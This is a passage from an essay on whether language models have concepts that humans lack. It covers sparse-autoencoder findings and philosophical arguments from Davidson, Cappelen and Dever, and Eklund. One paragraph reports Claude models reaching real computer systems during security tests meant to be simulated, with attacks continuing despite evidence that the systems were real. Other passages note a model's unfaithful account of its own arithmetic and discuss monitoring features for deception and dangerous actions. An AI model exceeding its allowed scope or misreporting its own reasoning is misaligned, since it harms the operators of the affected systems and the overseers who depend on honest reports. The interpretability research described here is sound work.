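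"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" trains one sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of another to test whether those features can be divided further. A feature for Einstein, for example, split into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. The paper concludes that the choice of dictionary size is subjective, and advises researchers to try several sizes and use whichever suits the task.

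The model might still have a concept of Einstein. We can analyse "uncle" into "brother" and "parent" and still use the concept of an uncle. But the dictionary doesn't show whether the model uses the whole concept or only its parts. To find out, we would have to intervene on the model and test whether the Einstein direction has any effect that the directions for its parts do not have.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) made an intervention of this kind in *A is for Absorption*. They asked Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, for the first letters of words, and found a feature that seemed to stand for words beginning with S. It responded to most such words but not to "short", for which a different feature, specific to variants of that word, was active instead. The second feature's direction was about a fifth as similar to the direction for S as the first's was, but the feature was about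 five times as active, so it supplied a similar amount of the information.

Switching off the "short" feature changed the model's answer far more than switching off any other feature. The effect was no longer significant when Chanin and colleagues removed the part of the feature's direction that pointed towards S before switching it off. The model therefore did treat "short" as a word beginning with S, and the dictionary had stored this fact in the narrower "short" feature. They call this "feature absorption".

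Absorption happens because the sparsity penalty favors having fewer active features. Since "short" begins with S, separate features for the word and its first letter would both have to be active whenever the word occurs. If the feature for "short" also represents the first letter, only one has to be active. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data made from four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one could occur only together with another, the more general feature did not activate wherever the narrower one was active. They also found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published.

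If we read the model's concepts straight from the dictionary, we would credit the model with the grue-like concept "begins with S but is not 'short'". The interventions show that this concept belongs to the dictionary, not the model. Anyone who searches a model for concepts that people lack will have to rule out many exceptions of this kind.

### How much depends on the random seed?

A sparse autoencoder starts training with random weights set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same layer of the small model Pythia 160M. Each had about 33,000 features and received the same text in the same order, so only the seeds differed. An algorithm then paired every feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall.

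Paulo and Belrose measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. That allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees, so the test is not very strict. Even so, 42 per cent of the features were shared. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30 per cent. When they trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight.

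Some of the unshared features had convincing labels. One label, "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", scored 0.87 out of 1 for how well it picked out the right passages. That feature's partner in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that we should treat a dictionary as a useful way to divide up a model's activity rather than as a list of the features the model truly uses.

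Other results are more favourable to the method. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust across two seeds. Paulo and Belrose mention earlier studies of GPT-2 in which more than 90 per cent of features were shared, but note that these used smaller dictionaries and a different design. In the largest comparison so far, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For each feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature within the same angle of about 46 degrees.

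On average, a feature recurred in about 75 per cent of the other dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose's figure of 42 per cent is not directly comparable, because the model, layer and dictionary size differed, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the decoder directions. They also found that stability depends on the autoencoder's design. The table below compares three designs that use similar numbers of features at a time. "Almost all" means at least 95 per cent of the other dictionaries, and "almost none" means at most 5 per cent.

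| Design | Features active at a time | Variance explained by the reconstruction | Features that recur in almost all dictionaries | Features that recur in almost none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total activity | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |

The most stable design also gave the worst reconstructions, so researchers can't simply switch to it. In the TopK design, the share of unstable features fell with more training but levelled off at about 8 per cent.

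Gerasimov and colleagues defend sparse autoencoders mainly by arguing that unstable features affect the model much less than stable ones. Stable features are active a little over twice as often, so the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Removing the stable features still did far more damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Unstable features also tend to respond to fragments of spelling, capital letters and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their labels, compared with 11 per cent of the labels for stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4 per cent, compared with 32 per cent.

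The directions of the unstable features changed with the seed, but together they covered much the same region of the space in each run. Two surveyors could likewise describe the same field using different axes, one measuring distances north and east, the other along and across a slope. Gerasimov and colleagues showed with artificial data that this can happen. They made 80 features that pointed in unrelated directions in a 32-dimensional space and 20 that all lay in one plane. The autoencoders found the 80 in nearly every run, but a feature in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. The researchers don't claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

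The language model stayed the same in all these comparisons, so any difference between seeds must come from the autoencoder. An unstable feature may still point to a region that the model uses, but its exact boundaries depend on the autoencoder's random starting weights. Stability is therefore a useful test, but it can't detect a bias that all the runs share. For example, the sparsity penalty causes absorption, so a feature for words beginning with S could fail to activate on "short" in every run.

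In *From Found to Designed*, Shani (2026) cites both studies to argue that looking for concepts after training gives the weakest guarantee that they are really there. Shani would rather have developers build explicit concepts into models. Developers would still have to choose whether to take the concepts' boundaries from human reference works or let them form in training. Shani lists this choice among the open problems, under the question "Whose concepts?"

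### Can a network that has learned nothing have features?

A labelling method that is good at detecting learned concepts should fail on a network that hasn't learned any. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training sparse autoencoders on trained Pythia models of many sizes and on versions with random weights. In many settings, the autoencoders for the random and trained models scored similarly on how well their features' labels fitted and how well they reconstructed the activations.

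Even in a random network, different words produce different activations, so the activations preserve some of the patterns in the text. An autoencoder can find these patterns, and a language model can describe them. But they can't be categories the network learned to use, because it was never trained to predict anything. The patterns come from the people who wrote the text, and their names come from the language model that describes them.

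*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, compared features from the trained Pythia-1B model with features from a random network. The trained model's features did significantly better on most tests that check features against known properties of the text, but their label scores were only slightly higher. The random network's features did better on a test of whether removing the features for one property leaves other properties intact. *SAEBench* also warns against reading too much into such comparisons, because a probe applied directly to the activations, without an autoencoder, reached 94 per cent accuracy with the trained model and 84 per cent with the random one.

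Gerasimov and colleagues found a clearer difference. When they repeated their comparison of seeds on a GPT-2 with random weights, the large group of stable features nearly disappeared, although the labels could still score highly. So a high-scoring label is weak evidence that a model has a concept. A feature that recurs across seeds is better evidence, and the evidence is stronger still if changing the feature changes the model's behavior as the label predicts.

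### Weekdays in a circle

Two findings meet this last standard better than most. Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that several language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, and the months of the year as points on another. Both circles follow calendar order, with Sunday next to Monday and December next to January.

A circle suits counting that starts again at the beginning. With seven days, each step is 360/7 degrees, or about 51. To find the day four days after Friday, we turn four steps from Friday and reach Tuesday. On a straight line, we would run off the end and have to subtract seven. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions of this type and changed the position on the circle inside the models. The models' answers changed to fit the new position.

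Successful steering alone doesn't show that a direction is the model's own representation of something. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama 2-7B-Chat towards or away from 36 kinds of behaviour, using seven types of prompt to find the directions. Different types of prompt gave noticeably different directions for the same behaviour, but these worked about equally well. The calendar experiment tests a more exact prediction, that moving a point to the position for Thursday should make the model answer as if the question had been about Thursday. A direction that only made the model mention weekdays more often would fail this test.

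The circle also helps to explain why dictionaries differ. It spans two dimensions, while a feature in a sparse autoencoder has a single direction. Leask and colleagues mention that in GPT-2 it takes a group of features to trace out the circle of weekdays. One dictionary might have a feature for each day and another might have features that fall between days, and both could reconstruct the circle. Bhalla and others, in recent work cited by Gerasimov and colleagues, argue that concepts with several dimensions allow many equally valid dictionaries. In such cases, the model's category is the whole shape, and the method determines how it is divided into features.

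People supplied the names of the days, but the experimenters did not impose the circle in which the model arranges them, and nothing in the definition of a sparse autoencoder favours circles over lines. The model's circumstances explain the circle better than the method does, because the model learned from text by people who write about Monday following Sunday every week.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers

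The other finding comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's 2024 models, adds numbers such as 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, and the other works out its last digit from 6 and 9. The model needs both to get the exact sum. If the estimate places the sum between 88 and 97 and the last digit is 5, the answer can only be 95.

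When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the one, and then added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. The paths that Lindsey and colleagues traced contain no sign of this procedure. The model's circumstances again suggest a reason, since its training text contains many explanations of how to carry the one and hardly any descriptions of how a neural network adds.

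Lindsey and colleagues used a relative of the sparse autoencoder, so their features could also split or absorb one another, and people named them. But they confirmed the role of the two paths by changing the features and observing the effect on the answer. A different dictionary might divide the estimate into other ranges, but researchers using it would still have to explain why the size of the sum and its last digit depend on different parts of the computation.

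This example counts against the worry that researchers find only what they expect. The obvious human category was carrying, which the model's own output also suggested, but the researchers found something else by following the computation. Their finding was still easy to put into words, because it combines two familiar steps, rounding numbers and adding their last digits, in an unusual way.

### Putting internal activity into words

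Two methods from 2026 are meant to connect a model's internal activity with language more directly. Natural language autoencoders, as Pierucci and colleagues describe them, work like sparse autoencoders but use text as the intermediate representation. They turn a model's activations into a description in ordinary words, then reconstruct the activations from that description alone. A closer reconstruction indicates that the text preserved more of the information.

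The method lets researchers measure part of what the text fails to capture, because that part is missing from the reconstruction. But a perfect reconstruction would show only that the decoder can interpret the description, and a human reader may interpret it differently. Suppose a model groups whales with cod, and the description reads "a fish, loosely speaking". The decoder may have learned exactly which animals the encoder includes under "loosely speaking", but a human reader would have to guess and could easily get the boundary wrong.

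The other method is the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues present in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They use it to look for patterns of internal activity that make particular words more probable later in the output. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. Suppose that in a layer with two neurons, raising the first by 0.1 raises the model's score for the word "fish" by 0.06, and raising the second by 0.1 raises it by 0.08. The direction (0.6, 0.8) then increases the score for "fish" the most.

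Gurnee and colleagues call the set of all such patterns J-space. They compare it to a global workspace, which in psychology is a store of information that many mental processes can use. J-space makes up only part of a model's internal activity, so researchers can use the lens to ask how much of that activity the model could put into words.

The lens misses anything that affects a model's output without preparing it to use a particular word. The way Claude adds numbers shows that a model can depend on a process that doesn't appear in its own account. Because the lens also identifies patterns by the words they make more likely, a category that no word fits could appear only as a combination of words, such as "fish", "whale" and "swim", and we would have to infer the category from them.

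Pierucci and colleagues point out that both methods are good at finding things that a model represents but hasn't stated in its output. But if a model has a category for which no human concept exists, even the fullest description the model could generate of which inputs belong to it and how it affects the output might not give us a matching concept.

### Have researchers looked only where they had words?

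Pierucci and colleagues' main objection is to the evidence as a whole. Interpretability research has found features for countries, refusal, sentiment, deception and many other things that people already had names for. They ask why these features should be so familiar when a network could in principle organise its activity in an enormous number of ways. They compare this to the physicist Enrico Fermi's question of why we have seen no sign of alien life in such a large universe.

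Interpretability researchers have mostly looked for familiar categories. Probes start from a property that someone has chosen, and steering usually starts from two sets of texts that differ in a known way. Sparse autoencoders need no labels in training, but researchers tend to judge the resulting features by whether they can describe them. Because these methods favour human categories, we can't use the published findings to estimate how many other categories a model has.

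Concept Component Analysis, which Liu and colleagues propose as a replacement for sparse autoencoders, is limited by definition to human concepts. They define a concept as a hidden variable whose values are attributes that people can interpret, such as tense, topic or sentiment, and assume that such variables generate text. They then prove that, under certain conditions, a model's internal activity is approximately a weighted sum of the logarithms of these variables' probabilities, so a suitable method can recover each variable. They evaluate their method on pairs of texts that differ in a chosen property. This is a sensible way to find human concepts in a model, but it can't show that the model has no others, because the theory assumes from the start that text comes from human concepts.

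The astronomer Arthur Eddington imagined someone who fishes with a net whose holes are two inches wide and concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long. The catch doesn't support that conclusion, but it doesn't show that the sea is full of smaller fish either. Pierucci and colleagues accept that a model's training should produce a large overlap with human categories. Their objection removes a reason for thinking that the overlap is nearly complete, but it provides no evidence that the model has categories that humans lack.

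The results on random networks strengthen the objection. If a language model can write a good label for the features of an untrained network, it can probably find a human description for many features whose real boundaries differ from that description. Some of the categories that researchers count as human may only be close to human ones, like a concept of fish that also includes whales.

### What would an unbiased search require?

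Pierucci and colleagues propose to reverse the usual order. Researchers would first look for internal structure that recurs across many texts, then test whether it affects the model's behaviour, and only then ask what it means. They write the test as

P(Y | do(Z = z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z = z))

Here Z is the structure, z is its normal value, δ is how much the researchers change it, and "do" means that they set the value themselves instead of waiting for it to occur. Y is some measurable effect on the output, even one that people don't normally care about. Pierucci and colleagues give the example of whether the first and fifteenth words both contain the letter a.

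Almost any large change to a model's activity will have some effect, so researchers also need to push the model equally far in random directions. If steering along a candidate raises the frequency of an effect from 20 to 35 per cent, but random directions raise it to 33 per cent, little of the increase is specific to the candidate. Pierucci and colleagues also want researchers to choose their candidates and effects on one set of data and test them on another, because anyone who compares thousands of structures with thousands of effects will find some striking matches by chance. The causal test matters because features of sparse autoencoders can closely match a property of the input and still have little influence on what the model computes, as they report from experiments by Menon and others on artificial languages.

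Researchers would count a structure as a candidate for a concept without a human counterpart if it is stable and affects behaviour, but every attempt to label it gives a weak or inconsistent result. These conditions are not enough, because the feature for words beginning with S that omits "short" could meet all of them and still be a product of the sparsity penalty. Researchers would also have to look for each candidate with methods that make different assumptions, including some that neither treat features as single directions nor require only a few to be active at once.

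A search for structures without good labels would also be biased, because it would miss those that people can name. To estimate what share of a model's categories are human, researchers would have to collect every structure that passes the causal tests, draw a random sample, and only then try to describe the sampled structures. They would also have to test each description on borderline cases, such as wormholes and staircases for "transit infrastructure". Otherwise they would count a category as a human concept even if its label was only roughly right.

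Even this search would depend on assumptions. There are far more ways to divide up a model's states than anyone could test, so researchers need a rule for choosing what to test first, and their sample will miss any structure the rule never picks out. They can reduce this bias by using several rules and checking whether the estimates agree. Pierucci and colleagues have so far only outlined their search, and their examples of what it might find are hypothetical. Nobody yet knows what share of a model's categories have human counterparts.

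## How much must be shared before a model's concept can be understood?

If an unbiased search found that a model had a category with no human counterpart, people might still come to understand it, as they do with foreign words that have no exact translation. This may depend on how much they already share with the model. The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) thought we must share a great deal with anyone we can recognise as a speaker.

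### Could a speaker's concepts be wholly untranslatable?

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1973) attacks the idea that different peoples or periods have different conceptual schemes, each with its own way of organising experience and its own truths. He starts from the premise that people with different schemes would speak languages that can't be translated into each other. This failure of translation would have to be total or partial, and he argues that we can't make sense of either.

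Davidson first considers total failure of translation. He says a conceptual scheme either organises the world or fits it. He compares organising to tidying a closet, which means arranging the shirts and shoes inside it. Similarly, if foreign speakers organise the world differently from us, we and they must be organising some of the same things. Once we notice that they group whales with cod, we have identified their words for whales and cod, and so have translated part of their language.

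The other possibility is that a scheme fits the world. But a scheme that fits all possible evidence is true. As Wrisley (2011) explains in *Davidson on the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, a wholly different scheme would then have to be true but untranslatable. Davidson replies that we have no grasp of truth in a language apart from translation. When we explain that the German sentence "Schnee ist weiß" is true if snow is white, we are translating it. If we could not translate any sentence of a language, we could not say what would make any of them true.

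Partial failure needs a different argument. Someone starting to interpret an unknown language can observe little more than which sentences its speakers accept, and when. Whether a speaker accepts a sentence depends on both what she believes and what she means by it. In Davidson's example, a ketch sails past and your companion admires the "yawl". Both boats have two masts, but they differ in where the smaller one stands. Your companion may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl, but if his eyesight is good and his view is clear, he more probably uses "yawl" differently from you.

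You can draw this conclusion only if you assume that he sees what you see and believes mostly what you would believe in his place. An interpreter therefore has to treat a speaker as right about most things to find out what he means by anything. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998), interpretation forces us to find that the speaker's beliefs are largely true and largely like our own. Some differences will remain, but Davidson holds that no evidence could force us to treat any of them as a difference in concepts instead of beliefs. So he finds no clear sense in the idea of a partly different conceptual scheme either.

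The argument about total failure is stronger as a claim about what we could recognise than about what could exist. A dog watching two people play chess sees them move pieces of wood but cannot discover that one of them is in check. Davidson could answer that we can describe what the dog misses only because we know chess, while nobody can describe what we would be missing. But we would be equally unable to describe it if our understanding were limited like the dog's.

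A language model produces English, so it is not wholly untranslatable. The argument about partial failure is more relevant, and it allows for the concepts that concern interpretability researchers. An interpreter has to find agreement with a system about most things, but the system could still have a few concepts that we lack.

### When translation finds nothing to match

Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, give two reasons to doubt that we can always apply Davidson's method to an AI system and get a translation, as a follower of Davidson might say. They use "content" to mean what a sentence or an internal state means, and "alien content" to mean content that people don't have.

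Their first reason is that we might recognise that a system is sorting things intelligently and still find that none of our categories matches its sorting. They imagine that people in a community are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches hospital records, weather data, traffic records and much else for the crucial factor, and picks out some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor might be an undiscovered disease, which we would only need to name. But it might also be a cause that doesn't fit our categories of disease, weather or violence, and we would hardly know what kind of thing to look for.

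Davidson could rightly point out that we have translated a good deal here, since we can name the patients, the birds and the weather. But knowing these three members doesn't give us the category, because we still wouldn't know how to recognise a fourth.

The second reason is that the method requires a speaker who, depending on the version, has beliefs and desires, acts rationally, or knows things. Cappelen and Dever think that the AI systems they discuss have nothing like desires and only distant analogues of beliefs. They add that we might still interpret such systems through our own desires, because people build them to serve a purpose.

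This second reason could also help Davidson. He could say that a system without beliefs is not a speaker to be interpreted, and so has no alien concepts. Cappelen and Dever need it to be possible for a system to have content without beliefs. That is easier to accept if a concept is only a system's way of sorting things, but then we need some other reason to say that the system's states mean anything.

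Newer models weaken the claim that the method has nothing to work on. Pierucci and colleagues mention research by Mazeika and others, who asked language models to choose between outcomes and found the choices consistent enough to describe as stable preferences. Beliefs are harder to establish. In 2026 Anthropic investigated incidents in which its Claude models had reached real computer systems during security tests that were supposed to be simulated. In its written reasoning, one model, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, despite strong evidence that they were real. But making the evidence clearer did not reliably stop the attacks, and Anthropic warned against inferring what the model "believed" from its written reasoning alone. Davidson's interpreter starts from the sentences a speaker holds true, and with a model we may not know which sentences those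 are.

### If a lion could talk

Wittgenstein wrote in the *Investigations* that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it. Just before this, he says that we might master the language of a country with entirely strange traditions and still not understand its people, because we can't find our feet with them. So even if we knew the lion's vocabulary, we would not understand it. We understand what people tell us partly because we know why someone would say it, and it is hard to imagine what reasons a lion would have for telling us something.

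Cappelen and Dever's version of this thought starts from a claim about a pet rock. Suppose someone says that the rock means that it is snowing, and that a cluster of quartz crystals on its upper left side gives it this meaning. We wouldn't believe this, even if we accepted that rocks might come to mean things in a different way from people, because the position of some crystals can't do any of the things that meanings do.

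Meanings help us explain what people do, judge whether it was reasonable and pass on information. Something in an AI system would have to play similar roles before we could credit the system with content, but other details could vary, as they can with recessions. A recession is a slowdown in economic activity, so creatures without money or banks could have one if they began to barter less, but not just because they all needed haircuts.

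The roles content plays for us depend on facts that could have been different. We have senses, keep track of particular objects as they move, trade information, and act on evidence that may be good or bad. Cappelen and Dever conclude that we can use these roles to understand another creature's content only if content plays similar enough roles for that creature.

Cappelen and Dever are fairly optimistic about understanding the lion, since it resembles us in many of these respects. Our pets resemble us more, because they share some of our social life as well as much of our biology. The ocean in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris* is at the other extreme. It is a single living being the size of a sea, with no obvious goals or states that track the world. Cappelen and Dever call AI systems "fundamentally different, but not alien". These systems plausibly lack appetites, fears and direct control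 of a body, so in these ways they are less like us than a lion is. But they contain neural networks, they tell some things apart as we do, and people built them to make distinctions that people need.

Their mention of neural networks doesn't support this comparison, because lions and pets have real neurons. The purposes people give AI systems support it better, and for language models we can add the human text they learn from. But a conclusion about a whole system may not hold for each of its concepts. The concept of a prime number depends on counting and dividing, which a model can take part in. Hertzberg describes our concept of pain as growing out of the way hurt children cry and adults comfort them. A model learns the word from what people have written about pain, without going through this. So we may share enough with a model to understand its concept of a prime number, but too little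 to be sure we understand its concept of pain.

If even the roles of content turned out to be different, Cappelen and Dever would look for something more general behind those roles, then something more general again, with no fixed limit. Eklund doubts that there is an endless series of facts, each determining the one below it. He thinks there is one general account of what gives anything its meaning, along with narrower accounts for particular languages. If he is right, a system's states have meaning only if the general account covers that system, and we can't postpone the question by looking for a still more general account.

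### Degrees of strangeness

Cappelen and Dever's examples differ a great deal in how strange they are, and Eklund separates three degrees.

In the first, a language has unfamiliar predicates. "Grue" is one example, and a predicate for the unknown cause of early deaths could be another. However odd they are, such predicates still apply to some things and not to others, as "green" does. Eklund thinks languages with such predicates are plainly possible and may well exist among people, and he prefers not to call them alien.

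In the second case, the parts of a sentence are unfamiliar. Nearly every English statement picks something out and describes it, as "the whale is asleep" does. The philosopher Agustín Rayo has set out a language whose symbols are all of one kind, and none of them picks out or describes anything. Together, the symbols in a string determine a set of possible situations, much as coordinates determine a point, so the whole string can be true or false.

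In the third, the language has no sentences that are true or false. Cappelen and Dever suggest that GPT-3's outputs, if they mean anything, might express constraints on probabilities, such as "Consider rain twice as likely as snow." One can follow or ignore such a constraint, but it isn't true or false. We already have some language like this, since "ouch" expresses pain without stating anything. Eklund thinks it would be much stranger for a language to describe the world, as our statements do, without its sentences being true or false.

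The higher degrees are not always harder to understand. Internal states that raise or lower the probabilities of words may have content of the third kind, but we understand probabilities well and can calculate with them. A predicate is the most familiar kind of expression, but it could still apply to so many unexpected things that nobody could learn it.

A language can also look alien even though what it expresses is ordinary. The philosopher Peter Sullivan, discussing an idea of Frank Ramsey's, wrote that thought in which several expressions of one type combined into a proposition would be "altogether alien to us". He added that he did not mean nonsensical strings such as "Socrates Plato". Eklund answers that we can easily give such strings a sense. We could agree that two names in a row mean that their bearers are identical, so that "Socrates Plato" states, falsely, that Socrates is Plato.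 And "mortal senile wise" could mean that something is mortal, senile and wise.

Eklund therefore asks two questions about any supposed alien language. The first is whether it represents anything, since we can easily invent strings of symbols and pair them with possible situations, but this may not be enough to give the strings meaning. The second is whether a language that does represent something is really alien or only an unfamiliar notation.

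One way to answer both is to consider the language's users. If they understand "Socrates Plato" by first turning it into a thought with the structure of "Socrates is Plato", the language is alien only on the surface. Eklund isn't sure how far he accepts this approach. It would at least give interpretability researchers something to test, because they can examine how a model processes a sentence step by step.

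The approach could also have the opposite result. Gabe Dupre, a philosopher of linguistics, argues that networks trained by deep learning probably don't process language as people do. If he is right, a model's English sentences might look familiar but have an alien structure. Eklund raises this as speculation and finds several problems with it. For example, a general learning method could still pick up the structure English really has. He thinks the possibility is more serious for a language that AI systems develop by themselves.

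Eklund believes that alien languages are possible. He has no clear example of one, and relies on asking "why not?" and rejecting the arguments that they are impossible. This may be enough to support the claim that such languages could exist, but it gives us no reason to expect them in any particular model.

### Are there alien concepts that matter?

For interpretability, whether models depend on alien concepts matters more than whether such concepts are possible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the set of concepts that a machine understands C_M and the set that people understand C_H. The difference, C_M \ C_H, contains the machine concepts that people don't yet have. People could learn some of these with effort or a good explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve "alien concepts" for those that nobody could translate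 into human terms.

People often confuse concepts that humans lack with concepts that can't be described in human terms. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a structure that makes words far apart in the output more likely to share a letter. No human language has a word for this, but they say human terms could describe it completely. It would therefore belong to C_M \ C_H, the concepts a model has and humans lack, without being alien in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense.

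Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that AI systems based on neural networks have few or no alien concepts that are vital to their behaviour. They think interpretability research can't succeed unless some version of this is true. In their view, an explanation of a model should predict its output and also match the steps of its computation. If the important steps used concepts that nobody could understand, nobody could understand an accurate explanation of the model.

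Ayonrinde and Jaburi state a strong and a weak version of the conjecture. The strong version is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence in a certain class, given enough time, good explanations and tools such as external memory. The weak version replaces "everything" with "most". Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they offer no argument for either version, and they leave the definition of the class to later work. Until someone defines the class, the strong version is difficult to test, because its defenders could always say that a counterexample falls outside it.

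They do offer an analogy with computers. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory, so perhaps some intelligences can explain any other intelligence of the same class. But simulating a system is much easier than explaining it. A model with 8 billion weights needs roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight to produce a token. A person doing one of these operations every second, without stopping, would need about 500 years to produce one token. She would then know which token the model produced, but she might have no idea why.

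The weak version depends on how we measure "most". Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest using variance explained, the share of the differences in a model's behaviour that an explanation accounts for. A concept active in one conversation in ten thousand would hardly affect this figure. If the model used that concept to decide when to deceive someone, we could understand nearly all of its behaviour and still miss the part we most needed to know.

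### Are there more distinctions than descriptions?

Pierucci and colleagues argue mathematically that a model has more possible distinctions than people could ever describe. A layer's internal state is its list of activations, and a property is any set of such states. For example, all the states in which the Golden Gate Bridge feature is strongly active form a property, and so does a set of states picked at random. Two neurons that can only be on or off have four possible states. Each state is either in a given set or not, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 properties. Three such neurons have eight states and 256 properties, and in general N states have 2ᴺ properties.

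A description, whether in English, mathematics or computer code, is a finite string of symbols. With a finite alphabet, we could in principle list all of these strings from shortest to longest, putting those of equal length in alphabetical order. Every description would then have a number, so there can't be more describable properties than there are whole numbers.

Now suppose that activations can take any value on a continuous scale, so that there are infinitely many states. The mathematician Georg Cantor proved that an infinite set always has more subsets than a numbered list can contain. To see why, choose an endless series of different states, z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on, and build a new property from them. Put z₁ in the new property if the first property on the list leaves it out, and leave z₁ out if the first property includes it. Treat z₂ in the same way with the second property, and continue.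 The new property disagrees with every property on the list about at least one state, so no description on the list picks it out. (The recipe may itself look like a finite description of the new property. But it refers to what every description in our language means, so it belongs to a richer language, which would leave out other properties in turn.)

Pierucci and colleagues accept that this argument is only about possible properties, most of which are arbitrary divisions of the space of activations, not representations. They say it is an empirical question whether any of a model's actual representations lack a human counterpart. They also point out that real networks store numbers with limited precision. Such networks have a finite number of states, so we could describe any property by listing its members. But most properties would need enormous lists rather than the short descriptions that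 scientists can use.

This gap is large. If a layer has 1,000 neurons and each activation takes up 16 bits, the layer has 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible states. To specify an arbitrary property of these states, we would have to say whether each one has it. The number of yes-or-no answers has more than 4,800 digits, so no computer could store them all.

But no network could store them either. A network uses a distinction only if its later computation depends on which side of the distinction a state is on, and the weights and the input determine that computation. We can therefore always describe the distinction by its effects, for example as "the states of this layer from which the network, given this input, rates 'fish' as more probable than 'mammal'". Together with the weights and the program that runs them, this description picks out exactly one set of states. The weights of a model with 8 billion 16-bit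 weights take up 16 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

So a trained network of any size can't use a distinction that has no finite description, because the network's specification always supplies one. We could list every network that has a finite specification, just as we listed the descriptions, so the distinctions these networks use can't outnumber the whole numbers. No such network could use the properties that Cantor's argument adds. A thermostat uses only the distinction between temperatures above and below its setting, so we have no reason to suspect that it has concepts beyond our understanding, even though, by Cantor's argument, there are more sets of temperatures than descriptions.

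Pierucci and colleagues' own test for a representation leads to the same conclusion. It requires that researchers be able to say how to find the representation and change it, and written instructions for doing this are a finite description. Their search can therefore find only describable properties, and the cardinality argument gives no reason to expect it to find anything alien.

If a model has concepts that we can't understand, the obstacle must be the limit on how much people can grasp. Nobody can take in 16 gigabytes of numbers, and even a much shorter description might be too long. For example, the simplest accurate account of a category might be a rule with forty thousand exceptions. We could write that rule down and check cases against it, but nobody could think with it. This limit is less definite than a mathematical one, because it varies from person to person and rises with training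 and better tools.

### Pointing to a concept without understanding it

In an earlier book, *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) discuss a system that has learned to recognise photographs of stop signs. Changes that people can't see may make such a system misclassify a picture, so it can't be detecting quite what we mean by a stop sign. It must be responding to some very complicated property of the image data. Cappelen and Dever suppose that no human mind could grasp this property and that perhaps no human language could express it. They then name the property S and point out that the name gives us a way to express it.

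Pierucci and colleagues would say that the name "S" designates the property without interpreting it. Designating a representation means specifying which one we mean, by its name, its coordinates in the model or the procedure that finds it. Interpreting it means saying, in terms of human concepts, what distinction it makes. Scientists can often designate something before they can interpret it. For example, researchers can reliably identify variations in the rhythm and tempo of sperm whales' clicks, and the extra clicks the whales sometimes add, but they still don't know what most of these patterns communicate.

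Pierucci and colleagues imagine a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, to a piece of music that seems about to end and then doesn't, and to an exception that changes how one reads a legal rule. "An expectation that has to be revised" roughly describes these cases, but the feature might follow a more exact pattern that we have no concept for. Researchers could designate the feature by mapping its causes and effects in detail and still be unable to say concisely what it represents.

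It is hard to say what the missing answer would be. If having a concept means having mastered a technique, as Wittgenstein thought, then a person who could pick out the same new examples as the feature does, and see what follows from them, would already have the concept. She might not be able to define it in a sentence, but most of us can't define "game" either. A researcher who can only refer to the feature has to run the model to find out whether a new case belongs. She lacks the ability to tell for herself, and more facts about the feature might not give it to her.

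Designation is enough for some purposes. If a feature activated before every dangerous action in a series of tests, an overseer could stop the model whenever the feature activated, without knowing what it meant. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conjecture is therefore more important for explaining models than for controlling them. But an overseer who doesn't understand the feature can't predict which new situations will activate it.

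## Can people learn a concept that a machine formed first?

A person needs the machine's concept, or one close to it, to predict which new cases a machine's feature will respond to. Cappelen and Dever describe two options when we have no exact translation. We can find a concept of our own that is close enough to stand in for the machine's, which they call bridging, or we can acquire the machine's concept and use it ourselves, which they call integration.

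### Near counterparts

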